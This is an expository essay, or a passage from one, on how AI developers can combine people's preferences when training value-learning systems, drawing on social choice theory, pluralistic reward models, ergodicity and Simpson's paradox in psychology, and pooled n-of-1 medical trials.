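Choices that look technical can change the voting rule. A developer who collects ratings and fits them by least squares gets the average rating, which favours the gentle review. Many developers instead reduce each comparison to the majority's verdict before fitting. This gives the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head votes they win, and the blunt review comes first. Conitzer and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which the same 23 voters' rankings of options A, B and C produce a different winner under each of three rules. C wins by Borda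 count. A wins under instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first choices. B wins under ranked pairs, which overrides the narrowest majority when majorities form a cycle.

Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 why no rule for combining preferences can be treated as the neutral one. He considered rules that rank three or more options, accept any set of individual rankings, respect unanimous preferences, and order each pair using only people's preferences between those two. Any such rule makes one person a dictator.

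The problem is harder when some people care more than others, because comparisons record which answer people prefer but not how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would slightly rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which helps most users a little but greatly harms students who can't afford college without them. A more representative sample would include more poor students, but if they were still a minority, the majority's mild preference might still outweigh their strong need.

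If each person makes only one comparison, asking more people doesn't reveal how preferences differ from person to person. A 50–50 result could come from a population that is indifferent between two answers or from one split evenly between passionate supporters of each. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, two comparisons from each annotator can be enough, under fairly mild assumptions, to work out what types of people the population contains and how common each type is. So even a developer who cares only about the population has a reason to ask each person for more than one comparison.

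### What one random person can decide

The sample doesn't always have to be large. In the method called random dictatorship, a group picks one member at random and adopts that person's favorite option. *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences* (Anshelevich and Postl, 2015) treats people and options as points in a space, where the distance between a person and an option measures how bad the option is for that person. It proves that the expected total distance from the people to the chosen option is at most 3 − 2/*M* times the total for the best possible option, where *M* is the number of people.

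The factor of three has a short proof. Suppose X is the best option for the population as a whole, and the lottery picks Ruth, who is a distance *a* from X. Her favourite is at least as close to her as X is, so it lies at most 2*a* from X. Tom, at a distance *b* from X, is then at most *b* + 2*a* from Ruth's favourite. Averaged over every possible Ruth and Tom, *a* and *b* both equal the population's mean distance from X, which is the minimum average cost, so the lottery's average cost is at most three times that minimum. The factor is lower by 2/*M* because Ruth is at most *a* from her own favourite, whereas the general bound would allow 3*a*.

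The bound is tight. In a population of 100, suppose 99 people stand exactly at X and one stands halfway between X and a distant option W, with a very slight preference for W. If this person is 1 unit from X, the population's total distance from X is 1, and its total distance from W is 199. Random dictatorship chooses X 99% of the time and W 1% of the time, so the expected total distance is 2.98. A developer who always consulted the same person might pick the one who prefers W, and the total distance would then be 199 every time. In a larger population it would be larger, without limit. Both methods consult only one person, so the guarantee comes entirely from choosing that person at random.

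Consulting everybody improves the worst case only a little. Without randomness, no rule can guarantee a factor below 3, even if it uses everyone's complete ranking of the options. *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem* (Frank, 2026) gives a rule that reaches 2.5 using full rankings and a lottery, and earlier work showed that no rule based on rankings can get below 2.1126. These are worst-case figures, and a full count will often do much better than one person's favourite.

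A rule's expected cost doesn't show whether it carries a small risk of disaster, like the 1% chance of W. *Random Dictators with a Random Referee* (Fain, Goel and colleagues, 2018) proposes a "random referee" rule that reduces this risk by picking three people at random. Two of them name their favourites, and the third chooses between those two options. In the example with 99 people at X, W wins about 3 times in 10,000 under this rule, and the expected cost falls from 2.98 to about 1.06.

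Fain and colleagues measure risk by averaging the square of the cost ratio, which penalises very bad outcomes heavily. For the random referee this average never exceeds 21, while for any method that asks people only for their top few choices it can grow with the number of options. The random referee's guarantee on expected cost is weaker, at 4.583 times the optimum compared with 3 for random dictatorship. In the special case where the options are points on a plane and everyone's favourite suits them perfectly, its expected cost stays below 1.97 times the optimum, while methods that ask only for top choices can approach 2. Fain and colleagues don't know whether consulting more than three people would improve the guarantees much.

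### What the distance assumption rules out

These results assume the triangle inequality, meaning that going from one point to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (2023) gives a case where this is natural, in which a town is choosing where to put a public facility and residents' costs are their travel distances. The assumption is less obvious for values. If someone's cost is 1 for the gentle review and 9 for the blunt one, the two reviews must be at least 8 apart, so nobody else's cost can be below 4 for both.

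The assumption excludes people who are completely indifferent between two options when the choice matters enormously to someone else. The richer students in the Pell Grant example are nearly indifferent, because they lose almost nothing whether or not the chatbot mentions the grants. A poorer student who isn't told about them may lose a college education. Random dictatorship would usually pick a richer student, and there would be no guaranteed limit on the harm.

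The guarantees weaken sharply without the assumption about distances. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) surveys results for the case where each person has a fixed total of value to spread over *m* options. The worst-case loss then grows with *m*² for the best rule without randomness and roughly with √*m* for the best rule with it. *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* (2016) reports that if the theory assumes nothing about people's values, rules without randomness have no limit on their losses, and the worst-case loss of random rules grows at least in proportion to *m*. This matters for an AI because the number of answers it can give is practically unlimited. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) warns designers not to choose a rule for its performance with distances unless they are confident that the assumption holds.

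How often the lottery takes place also matters. If an AI consulted a new random person's preferences for every decision, good and bad draws would average out over thousands of decisions. If a developer instead built the whole system on the values of one randomly drawn person, the result of that draw would affect every decision.

### Keeping the disagreement

Some recent proposals avoid choosing a single winner. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) replace the single reward model with a small set of weighted reward functions. They call a set pairwise calibrated if, for any two answers, the total weight of the functions that score one higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. For the blunt and gentle reviews, two functions weighted 60% and 40% would be enough.

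They proved that the number of functions needed depends on the accuracy required, not on the size of the population. The reasoning is similar to that behind polling. If a developer picked 25 people at random and knew each one's complete preferences, the share of them who preferred one answer would typically be within about 10 points of the public's share, whether the public was a town or a country. A few people could therefore stand in for a population in this sense, provided they were chosen at random and the developer knew their preferences thoroughly.

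In practice nobody has anyone's complete preferences, so the method uses only the percentage of annotators who preferred each answer, with no record of who chose which. It trains one reward function, then adds others that correct the remaining error. In experiments, the resulting sets matched the annotators' split more closely than the best possible single reward function could. However, many different mixtures of people can produce the same percentages, so the functions may not correspond to any real group. A developer can use the set to show users several answers, let them choose a point of view, or pick a function at random for each request in proportion to its weight. Over many requests, picking at random gives minorities, on average, a share of the answers instead of none.

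A random sample may also include too few people from a small minority. In a sample of 1,000, only about 20 will come from a group that makes up 2% of the population. Survey researchers correct for this by selecting more people from small groups and giving each of them less weight in the overall average. AI researchers have tried changing the training method instead. MaxMin-RLHF fits a separate reward model to each group and trains the AI to do as well as possible for whichever group is worst off. In the manuscript example, this method would favor the gentle review because its lower rating is 5, compared with 1 for the blunt review.

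Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, tested MaxMin-RLHF on film reviews, with a majority that preferred positive text and a minority that preferred concise text. The minority had to supply about 20% of the data before its results came near the majority's. Their own method uses everyone's data to learn features that the groups share, and uses each group's data only to weight those features. It raised win rates by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF. Both methods aim to protect the worst-off group, however small it is, so the outcome depends heavily on who decides what counts as a group.

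### Prejudice in the sample

The most serious objection to this view is that a representative sample of the public will also share its prejudices. Suppose 30% of people trust advice less when it comes from someone with a foreign accent. About 30% of a good random sample will too, and their comparisons will help train the reward model.

Choosing participants by hand doesn't avoid prejudice, because any group has some, and a hand-picked group may share a prejudice that no one notices. A random sample at least lets researchers estimate how common a prejudice is, especially if developers keep each annotator's answers separate, as *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* recommends. Developers would still have to decide what to do about the prejudice they find.

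Voting rules offer little protection against prejudice. The Borda count tends to favour answers that few people strongly reject, so it may mark down a prejudice that divides the public, but not one that most people share. Halpern and colleagues show that a developer can remove reward functions that disagree unusually often with the population and still represent its divisions fairly well. This would exclude some extreme views, but also good views that are rare, such as those of abolitionists in a society where nearly everyone accepted slavery.

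Not every answer in the data reflects a value, good or bad. Ghafouri and colleagues place annotators' answers on a spectrum from genuine preferences to "non-attitudes", which people give because they were asked. They argue that researchers should find out which kind they have before considering how to combine them. Random selection can't help with this, because it determines only who answers.

A developer could ask a random sample for considered judgments instead of first reactions. Conitzer and colleagues suggest drawing on research into citizens' assemblies, which bring together people chosen to represent the public and usually give them time to hear evidence and discuss it. Discussion might weaken some prejudices, but it could also spread others. A developer could also exclude certain matters from any vote, as national constitutions do with basic rights, and let the sample decide the rest.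 The most important values would then depend on the few people who chose what to exclude.

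## The view that each person must be studied separately

In 1906, visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth, England, guessed the weight of an ox. Their average guess of 1,197 pounds was exactly right, but McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023) point out that only one visitor guessed that figure. This is another example of the population-to-individual problem. Similarly, an accurate average of how blunt people want an adviser to be might fit hardly any of the adviser's users.

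People who would study each person separately want researchers to follow individuals over time before asking what those individuals have in common. Their main argument is that researchers can't infer how a person will change from differences between people. For example, a survey might find that stressed people want blunter advice than relaxed people do, yet every person in the survey could want less blunt advice when stressed.

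### Molenaar's argument

The psychologist Peter Molenaar argued for studying each person separately in a 2004 manifesto for psychology as a science of the individual. According to *Ergodicity in psychology* (Hamaker and Schuurman, 2025), he borrowed the idea of ergodicity from thermodynamics. Physicists use it to ask when watching one system for a long time would teach them the same things as looking at many systems at one moment.

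Write *y*(*i*, *t*) for how blunt person *i* wants advice to be on occasion *t*. A researcher can average these numbers in two ways:

| One person over time | Many people at one time |
|---|---|
| [*y*(*i*, 1) + *y*(*i*, 2) + … + *y*(*i*, *n*)] / *n* | [*y*(1, *t*) + *y*(2, *t*) + … + *y*(*N*, *t*)] / *N* |

In an ergodic process, both averages approach the same number as *n* and *N* grow, whichever person and occasion the researcher picks. The variances, correlations and other statistics must match too.

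For this to happen, everyone must follow the same process, a condition called homogeneity. The truth-or-comfort example does not meet this condition. Ruth's average over time is 65, while the average across people on any given day is 50. Homogeneity would require a between-person variance of zero instead of 225. It would also require everyone to vary by the same amount and respond to events in the same way. Hamaker and Schuurman describe a 1993 study of schoolchildren who reported their effort and sense of control after each task. Some children tried harder once they felt in control, and others relaxed. A teacher who wanted more effort from both groups would have to treat them differently.

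The process must also be stationary, meaning that its statistical properties do not change over time. Hamaker and Schuurman give the example of students learning calculus, who are often frustrated at first and less so as they improve. A researcher who surveyed the class in the first week would get a poor estimate of any student's frustration over the whole term. Whether a process is stationary depends on the period studied. A person's wish for blunt advice might hold steady for a month but change a great deal over a career.

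According to Molenaar, most psychologists measure many people once or a few times, analyse how they differ, and use the results to explain what goes on inside a person. This inference is valid if the process is ergodic, but he argued that psychological processes almost never are, because people develop and differ from one another. He concluded that psychology as practised was incomplete, and that "what is lacking is the scientific study of the individual".

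Psychologists often describe personality with five broad traits, the Big Five, which they found by analysing how answers vary together across large groups of people. Molenaar and Cynthia Campbell later ran the same kind of analysis on one person at a time, using answers each person had given on many days. Lundh reports that the results differed between individuals and did not reproduce the structure found in groups. The five traits may describe well how people differ from one another without describing how any one person varies from day to day.

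### One direction within people, another between them

Three invented people, observed twice each, are enough to show how far the two kinds of pattern can come apart. On both occasions they report their stress and their wish for blunt truth, on scales from 0 to 10:

| | First occasion (stress, wish for truth) | Second occasion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (1, 3) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Ben | (4, 6) | (6, 4) | (5, 5) |
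| Carla | (7, 9) | (9, 7) | (8, 8) |

When Ana's stress rises by 2 points, her wish for the truth falls by 2, so her slope is −1. Ben's and Carla's slopes are also −1. But across the three people's averages, wish for the truth rises by 1 point for each extra point of stress, a slope of +1. A developer who surveyed them only on the first occasion, or only on the second, would also find +1.

Suppose the developer builds an adviser that gets blunter as users get more stressed. When Ana has a bad week, it becomes harsher just when she wants comfort. The survey result is still useful for guessing what a new user prefers. If the developer knows only that her stress is usually 8, it is reasonable to guess that she likes blunt advice, because Carla does. The developer can use the slope between people to help predict which kind of person someone is, and the slope within people to help predict how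 that person will react to a change.

Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. In the usual textbook case, a trend found in every subgroup disappears or reverses when researchers combine the subgroups. Kievit and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, extended the idea to cases where psychologists treat a pattern between people as a pattern within each person. In the example, each person is a subgroup made up of his or her own occasions.

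*Ecological fallacy*, an article on the mistake of applying group statistics to individuals, explains that fast typists make fewer errors than slow ones because they have more practice. But anyone who tries to type faster than usual makes more errors. Hamaker and Schuurman imagine a similar pattern with alcohol and anxiety, in which every person in a diary study feels calmer after a drink, but people who drink more are more anxious on average. A doctor who had only the diaries might think that anxious patients needed to drink more, while someone who had only a survey comparing different people might think that a drink makes people anxious right away.

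Patterns within people and patterns between people can also differ in less dramatic ways. *What ergodicity means for you* (2024) uses simulated data to illustrate that processes within people are independent of differences between them. A researcher can't infer one pattern from the other without further assumptions.

### What a single survey measures

A survey that asks each person once doesn't measure either pattern cleanly. Hamaker (2024), in *The Curious Case of the Cross-Sectional Correlation*, gives an expression for how the two combine. In its simplest form, if everyone has the same within-person correlation, it is

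*r*(survey) = √(*b*₁*b*₂) × *r*(between) + √((1 − *b*₁)(1 − *b*₂)) × *r*(within)

Here *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the shares of the variance in the two measures that come from lasting differences between people. For bluntness, the share is 225 out of 625, or 0.36. Suppose it is also 0.36 for stress. Suppose too that the correlation between people's long-run averages is +0.5 and the correlation within each person is −0.5. The survey will then find

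0.36 × 0.5 + 0.64 × (−0.5) = −0.14

A reader of that survey would conclude that stress and the wish for blunt truth are hardly related, although they are fairly strongly related both between people and within them. The two weights add up to 1 here only because both measures have the same *b*. If *b* differs between the measures, the weights add up to less than 1, and the survey's correlation can be weaker than both the between-person and within-person correlations.

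Researchers who want the between-person correlation often ask each person several times and correlate the averages. Haslbeck and Epskamp, in *Observed correlations between person-means depend on within-person correlations*, show that this removes the problem only gradually, because an average of a few answers still contains some of that person's ups and downs. With the same figures, averages of 4 answers would correlate at about +0.19, and averages of 100 at about +0.48, close to the true +0.5. With fewer than 4 answers per person, the correlation could even be negative.

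### Six samples, turned on their side

Molenaar's argument was mostly theoretical. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, tried to measure how much group and individual results differ in practice. They reanalysed six existing samples of repeated measurements from people in the United States and the Netherlands. In one, 43 people with anxiety or depression and 35 healthy people rated their moods and behaviour four times a day for 30 days. Another came from a Dutch diary project open to the general public, and a third consisted of heart recordings.

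The method is easy to picture as a table with a column for each person and a row for each occasion. Reading down a column gives one person's history, from which the researchers calculated that person's correlation between, say, fear and avoiding activities. Reading across a row gives a group of people measured once each, as in an ordinary survey, and the researchers calculated the same correlation for each row. They ended up with two collections of correlations from the same data, one for individuals and one for groups. The averages were as follows, with the standard deviation of each collection in brackets:

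| Correlation between | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood and loss of pleasure | 0.47 (0.23) | 0.75 (0.07) |
| Depressed mood and worry | 0.40 (0.22) | 0.71 (0.08) |
| Fear and avoidance | 0.23 (0.23) | 0.46 (0.11) |
| Heart rate and its variation with breathing | −0.35 (0.22) | −0.39 (0.08) |
| Positive and negative feelings, people with personality disorders | 0.05 (0.23) | 0.01 (0.09) |
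| Positive and negative feelings, people with depression | −0.33 (0.28) | −0.26 (0.07) |
| Positive and negative feelings, mindfulness trial | −0.58 (0.21) | −0.50 (0.09) |
| Calmer positive and negative feelings, Dutch public | −0.46 (0.21) | −0.66 (0.07) |
| More intense positive and negative feelings, Dutch public | −0.39 (0.22) | −0.43 (0.08) |

Fisher and colleagues judged that the averages agreed in four of the nine comparisons, all involving correlations between positive and negative feelings. The heart-rate averages also look close, but the individual average fell to −0.18 once the researchers removed the influence of each moment on the next. In all nine comparisons, the individual correlations were 2.1 to 4 times as spread out as the group correlations.

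These differences could matter for treatment. Therapists who treat phobias by gradually exposing patients to what they fear expect less avoidance to lead to less fear. Fear and avoidance always went together at the group level, but some individuals showed no connection, and Lundh notes that a few were more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid. The correlation between depressed mood and worry ranged from −0.11 in one person to 0.89 in another.

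The gap between the group and individual correlations in the first sample is probably partly due to its mix of patients and healthy people. Patients score higher on depressed mood, loss of pleasure and worry, which raises the group correlation even if these symptoms hardly move together from hour to hour within a person. A sample of only patients might have given a group correlation closer to the individual ones.

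### Comparing people with averages

In a 2019 letter, *A squared standard error is not a measure of individual differences*, Ellen Hamaker and Oisín Ryan argued that the two spreads Fisher and colleagues had compared are different kinds of quantity. The spread of the individual results depends on how much people differ, while the spread of the group results is essentially a standard error. It depends on how much a whole group's result changes from one occasion to the next, and it shrinks as the group grows.

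The figures for depressed mood bear them out. On a scale from 0 to 100, the standard deviation was 22.01 for individuals and 2.77 for groups, so individuals appeared to vary about eight times as much. But each group result was an average over 78 people. If 78 people's scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 22.01, their average varies by

22.01 / √78 ≈ 2.5

So averaging alone accounts for nearly all of the difference. With four times as many people, the group figure would have been about half as large and the ratio about 16, even if individuals varied no more than before. Across all 15 measures in the paper, individuals varied 7.85 times as much as groups on average. The groups mostly had between 52 and 83 members, and the square roots of those numbers are 7.2 and 9.1.

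The same mistake affects the paper's most alarming claim, that only 68% of individual correlations fall within a range that should contain 99.7% of them based on the group data. A narrow range for a group's correlation means that the correlation was measured precisely for the group, and it doesn't predict where individual correlations will fall.

The agreement on simple averages, which Fisher and colleagues found for 14 of the 15 measures, is also weak evidence about ergodicity. If every person is measured on every occasion, averaging each person's scores and then averaging across people gives exactly the same overall mean as averaging each occasion's scores and then averaging across occasions, however different the people are. Average correlations calculated in these two ways can differ, so the disagreements between them are more informative.

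In *Reply to Hamaker and Ryan*, Fisher, Jeronimus and Medaglia (2019) defended studying what their subtitle calls "within-sample temporal instability in cross-sectional estimates". A survey result does change when researchers question the same people again, and anyone who relies on a single survey should know by how much. But for depressed mood, the change is about what independent ups and downs in 78 people would produce, and it does not measure how well the survey describes each of them.

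The objection leaves the individual correlations themselves standing. Take fear and avoidance again. If everybody had the same true correlation of 0.23, chance would still make the estimates differ, because each rests on about 130 reports. The usual formula for the standard error of a correlation gives

(1 − 0.23²) / √129 ≈ 0.08

The observed spread was 0.23, nearly three times as large, and it was still 0.21 after the researchers removed the influence of earlier moods on later ones, so people really did differ. The evidence is weaker for the depressed patients in the sixth row of the table. They had the widest spread, 0.28, but gave only 30 to 60 reports each, so chance alone would produce a spread of between 0.12 and 0.17. In both cases the right benchmark is the chance variation in one person's estimate, which does not depend on the number of people in the group.

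### Reversals in the brain

A more recent study avoids the problem by comparing the direction of relationships instead of their spread. In *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, Mistry, Branigan and colleagues (2026) used brain scans of more than 4,000 children playing a simple game. An arrow appears and the child presses a button to show its direction, but on 60 of the 360 trials a stop signal follows and the child has to hold back. The game measures cognitive control, here the ability to cancel an action already under way.

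The researchers began, as most brain researchers do, by calculating each child's average reaction time and average brain activity, then checking whether children with slower reactions had more or less activity in a given region. Next, they checked whether the region was more or less active within each child on that child's slower trials. The two analyses gave different results across much of the brain, with opposite signs in some regions.

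How long a child takes to cancel a response is harder to measure, because a successful stop produces no response to time. Earlier methods needed many trials to produce one estimate per person. Mistry and colleagues built a statistical model that estimates this time on every stop trial, along with how much the child was slowing down in anticipation of a signal. These estimates showed reversals too. They depend on the model's assumptions, but they agree with the results from ordinary reaction times, which do not. The researchers also found that the links between brain and behaviour differed between children who adjusted their control in helpful ways and those who adjusted it in unhelpful ways, so homogeneity failed even in the within-person results.

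Some of the disagreement between the two analyses could come from their slightly different measures of brain activity. Between children, the researchers used the difference in activity between successful stops and ordinary button presses, while within children they used changes in the signal from trial to trial. The associations between children were also weak, with correlations as small as 0.05 in the published maps. Still, with thousands of children and reversals on several measures, it would be unsafe to treat a comparison of children as a description of what happens in one child's brain.

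### When inference works without ergodicity

Fisher and colleagues wrote that group findings apply to individuals only if the process is ergodic. Adolf and Fried (2019), in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, replied that this condition is stricter than necessary. Ergodicity requires every statistic to match, but a researcher usually wants to carry over only one or two. They prefer a continuum, on which a process may be ergodic once the researcher has accounted for certain differences. They call this conditional equivalence.

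Ana, Ben and Carla are an example. Their process is not ergodic, since their averages are 2, 5 and 8. But if the researcher subtracts each person's own averages from that person's scores, all three have the same two observations left, (−1, +1) and (+1, −1). Once the researcher knows each person's usual level, anything learned about Ana's reaction to stress also applies to Ben and Carla. The researcher must, however, observe each person often enough to know that level.

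Researchers may also need to study different timescales separately. Adolf and Fried mention that psychological effects within a day may differ from effects between days. Someone might want comfort in the hour after a rejection letter and frank advice by the weekend. A study that pools all occasions would obscure this difference, even if it followed only one person.

Researchers can also design a study to meet the condition. In a clinical trial, they randomly assign patients to a drug or a placebo, so that the groups differ only by chance in everything else, including things nobody has measured. The difference in outcomes then estimates the drug's average effect. Doctors prescribe the drug to individuals on that basis, without first checking whether the outcome, such as blood pressure, is ergodic.

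But the result holds for the average patient. Suppose developers randomly gave users blunt or gentle reviews of their manuscripts, and blunt reviews made 70% of users 10 points more satisfied and the other 30% 10 points less satisfied. The experiment would find an average gain of 4 points:

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4

The developers would be right that bluntness helps on average, but nearly a third of their users would not benefit from it. They would need to find out how the two groups differ, or test both styles on the same user more than once.

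Researchers can also write down a theory of the underlying process. *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* (2024) explains how formal theories can indirectly connect patterns within a person to patterns between people. For typing, the theory might be that practice improves both speed and accuracy, and that each typist trades one for the other from moment to moment. This theory predicts the patterns both between and within typists. Researchers could then use a survey as a partial test of a theory about individuals, without assuming that the pattern across people also holds within each person.

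### From one person to everyone

Molenaar mainly warned against inferring from a population to a person, but in value learning the inference more often runs from a person or a few annotators to a population. Hamaker and Schuurman describe generalisation between the levels as working in both directions, and when ergodicity fails, it fails in both. If human values were ergodic, a developer could learn everybody's values by following one person for long enough. The failure of ergodicity is therefore the best argument for studying individuals closely, and also a reason not to let any of them stand in for the rest.

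The invented example shows how large the mistake could be. A developer who had studied only Ana would find that her wish for the truth equals 4 minus her stress. Applied to Carla, whose stress averages 8, the formula predicts −4, which is not on the scale. Carla's actual average is 8, even though her wish for the truth falls with stress at the same rate as Ana's.

As with small-N studies, close observation of a few people could still show how stress affects preferences, but only if people respond in similar ways. Hamaker and Schuurman warn that even if two people match in every respect, others may not, so testing thoroughly whether people are alike may need many people with many observations each.

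The fear and avoidance data suggest how easily a small study could miss the exceptions. After allowing for chance, the correlations in that sample averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of about 0.21. If they followed a bell curve, about 14% of people would have a negative correlation, and a random group of twelve would include none of them 16% of the time. Nobody has shown that reactions to advice vary as much as reactions to fear, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to vary less.

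Developers who fit one reward model to many annotators risk the opposite mistake. If anxious people happen to prefer blunt answers, the model may learn to give blunter answers whenever a message sounds anxious, and then do so to a regular user who is having a bad day. Random assignment can only partly solve this, because a developer can vary the tone of an answer at random but can't ethically make users anxious at random. Learning how a person's wishes change with anxiety therefore requires studying that person on both good days and bad ones. Preferences may also drift, and moral choices in particular can change from one occasion to the next, so the developer might have to keep returning to the same people.

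Some psychologists who favour the study of individuals dismiss population research. James Lamiell argued in 2018 that studies of how people differ are really a kind of demography. *Adoption of population-level statistical methods did transform psychological science*, a reply, maintains that these statistical methods changed psychology for the better. An AI developer needs demography to choose one default tone for an adviser, or one rule on what it may refuse.

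Studying everyone separately also takes a lot of data, and with too little it can be less accurate than assuming everyone is average. A single answer from Ruth typically misses her long-run average by 20 points, while assuming that a randomly picked person is average typically misses by only 15. Two answers from her do slightly better, with a typical error of about 14. Learning how she reacts to stress takes far longer than learning her average. For the Dutch diaries, Fisher and colleagues used only people who had completed at least 44 surveys, and even 44 reports leave a typical error of about 0.13 in a correlation of 0.4. Few users would answer 44 questions about their mood before getting useful advice.

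## The view that single-person studies should be pooled: n-of-1 trials

Doctors face the same shortage of data. They know from large trials what a drug does on average, but watching one patient for a few weeks gives them only a rough idea of what it does for that patient. People who favour pooling would use both kinds of evidence by running a small experiment on each person and combining the results, so that each person's data also improves the estimates for everyone else.

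### An experiment on one patient

Suppose a man suspects that his statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, is making his muscles ache. In an n-of-1 trial, a pharmacist prepares several pairs of identical-looking bottles, with the statin in one bottle of each pair and a placebo, a tablet with no active ingredient, in the other. A computer randomizes the order within each pair. The man takes tablets from one bottle at a time, perhaps for a month each, and scores his pain every day. Neither he nor his doctor knows which tablets he is taking (blinding). Between bottles he may take nothing for a while (a washout period) to let the last treatment's effects fade. *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials* (Schmid and Yang, 2022) also describes an "analytic washout", in which the patient switches straight to the next treatment and the researchers ignore the first scores after the switch.

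At the end, the doctor subtracts the average placebo score from the average statin score in each pair. If four pairs give differences of 3, 1, 4 and 2 points, the mean is 2.5 with a standard error of about 0.6, so the statin probably makes this man's pain worse. More pairs would make the estimate more precise, even with only one participant.

Doctors tried treatments on and off in single patients long before they did it systematically. In *The history and development of N of 1 trials*, Mirza, Punja and colleagues (2017) describe a patient in 1676 whose swollen legs improved in laced stockings, worsened when someone talked him out of them, and recovered when he put them back on. They regard a 1953 experiment by Hogben and Sim as the landmark. Hogben and Sim gave one patient inert lactose, a stimulant and the drug prostigmine for at least eight periods each, without the patient or the doctor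 knowing the order. They complained that group trials left out how differently individuals respond, which may matter most in practice. Few doctors noticed, possibly because the paper appeared in a non-clinical journal.

Guyatt, Sackett and colleagues gave the method its present name in 1986, in *Determining Optimal Therapy*. Their interest began with a man whose asthma remained poorly controlled on several drugs, including theophylline. He stopped his trial after two pairs of periods because the difference was already obvious to him. The researchers then revealed the order, which showed that he had been much worse on theophylline, and he stayed better without it.

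This worked because his symptoms returned soon after each change. According to Schmid and Yang, an n-of-1 trial needs a patient with a stable, long-term condition and a treatment that starts and stops acting quickly. The outcome must be easy to measure and return to its starting level after each period. There should also be real doubt about which treatment is better and reason to think that patients respond differently. *First-in-human to proof-of-concept*, a 2026 review of experimental medicine, still finds the method largely confined to conditions with stable baselines and reversible effects. Blood pressure tablets can be tested this way, but surgery to remove an appendix can't, because it is permanent.

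### From single trials to a population

Zucker, Schmid and colleagues (1997), in *Combining single patient (N-of-1) trials to estimate population treatment effects*, used a series of such trials to learn about patients in general as well as about each participant. Their example was amitriptyline, an antidepressant, as a treatment for the chronic pain condition fibromyalgia. Methods of this kind use a model with two levels, one for people and one for occasions. Write *d*(*i*, *r*) for the difference between the two treatments that person *i* reports in pair *r*. Then

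*d*(*i*, *r*) = μ + *u*(*i*) + *e*(*i*, *r*)

Here μ is the average effect in the population. *u*(*i*) is the lasting amount by which person *i*'s effect differs from that average, and its variance across people is τ². *e*(*i*, *r*) covers everything that makes one pair of periods differ from the same person's other pairs, and its variance is σ². The truth-or-comfort example has the same structure, with a person's answer in place of the difference between treatments. In that example, μ is 50, the between-person variance τ² is 225 and the within-person variance σ² is 400.

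With these figures, the formula used earlier gives a typical error of 5.1 points in the estimate of μ for ten people with ten answers each. Araujo, Julious and Senn (2016), in *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials*, show that a common shortcut, treating every pair of periods as independent regardless of which patient it came from, gives the wrong typical error. With the same hundred answers, it would give about 2.5 points, half the true figure. An AI developer makes the same mistake by counting comparisons but not annotators.

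The number of people a study needs depends on its purpose. Araujo and colleagues point out that one patient can be enough to show that a treatment makes a difference to somebody. Similarly, a careful trial on Ruth alone could disprove the claim that a bad night never changes what anyone wants from an adviser. When a developer estimates the average preference of the ten people in the study, only their variation from occasion to occasion matters, and the typical error is 2.0 points. The error rises to 5.1 when the developer draws a conclusion about the public, because another ten people would have had different averages.

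### What one person's estimate borrows from others

The two-level model also improves the estimates for individuals. Suppose a new user, Nadia, gives four answers that average 80. Some of that is probably luck. People whose long-run average really is 80 are rare, and it is more common for someone nearer 65 or 70 to give four unusually blunt answers. Partial pooling allows for this by combining Nadia's average with the population's:

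estimate = *w* × (her average) + (1 − *w*) × μ

*w* = τ² / (τ² + σ²/*n*)

With four answers, σ²/*n* is 400/4 = 100, so her own average gets a weight of 225/325, or 0.69. The estimate is

0.69 × 80 + 0.31 × 50 ≈ 71

This estimate has a typical error of 8.3 points, compared with 10 for Nadia's own average and 15 for assuming that she is like the average person. As she gives more answers, her own data count for more. The table assumes that her average stays at 80:

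| Answers from Nadia | Weight on her own average | Estimate | Typical error, partial pooling | Typical error, her average alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 15 | no estimate |
| 1 | 0.36 | 61 | 12 | 20 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 71 | 8.3 | 10 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 77 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 79 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The weight depends on how much people differ, so the same formula covers both the view that each person needs separate study and the view that a few people are enough. If everyone had the same long-run average, τ² would be zero, and a hundred answers from one woman would describe the public as well as one answer from each of a hundred people. If people differed very much, the weight would be close to 1, and other people's answers would be almost useless for estimating Nadia's preferences.

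Partial pooling lowers the average error across everyone, but it makes estimates less accurate for unusual people. For someone whose true average is 90, estimates from four answers will average about 78, which is 12 points too low. The formula also works best when people's averages follow a bell curve. Suppose half the public had a true average of 35 and the other half 65. Someone whose four answers averaged 80 would almost certainly have a true average of 65, but the formula would still give 71.

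A developer must also estimate τ² from the data, which takes more than a handful of people. With five people and four answers each, the estimate would typically be off by about 230, which is as large as the true value of 225. With fifty people, it would be off by about 67. So even someone who mainly wants to learn about individuals needs data from a fair number of them.

### Two series of trials on statins

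Many people stop taking statins because of aches or tiredness, although blinded trials with more than 80,000 participants have found no more symptoms on statins than on placebo. Two British research groups studied such people using n-of-1 trials.

*Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial of Statin, Placebo, and No Treatment* (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of SAMSON, a trial of 60 people who had all given up statins because of side effects that began within two weeks. Each participant received 12 bottles, one for each month, in random order. Four held a statin, four held placebo tablets and four were empty. Participants scored their symptoms from 0 to 100 every day on a phone app, and 49 completed the year.

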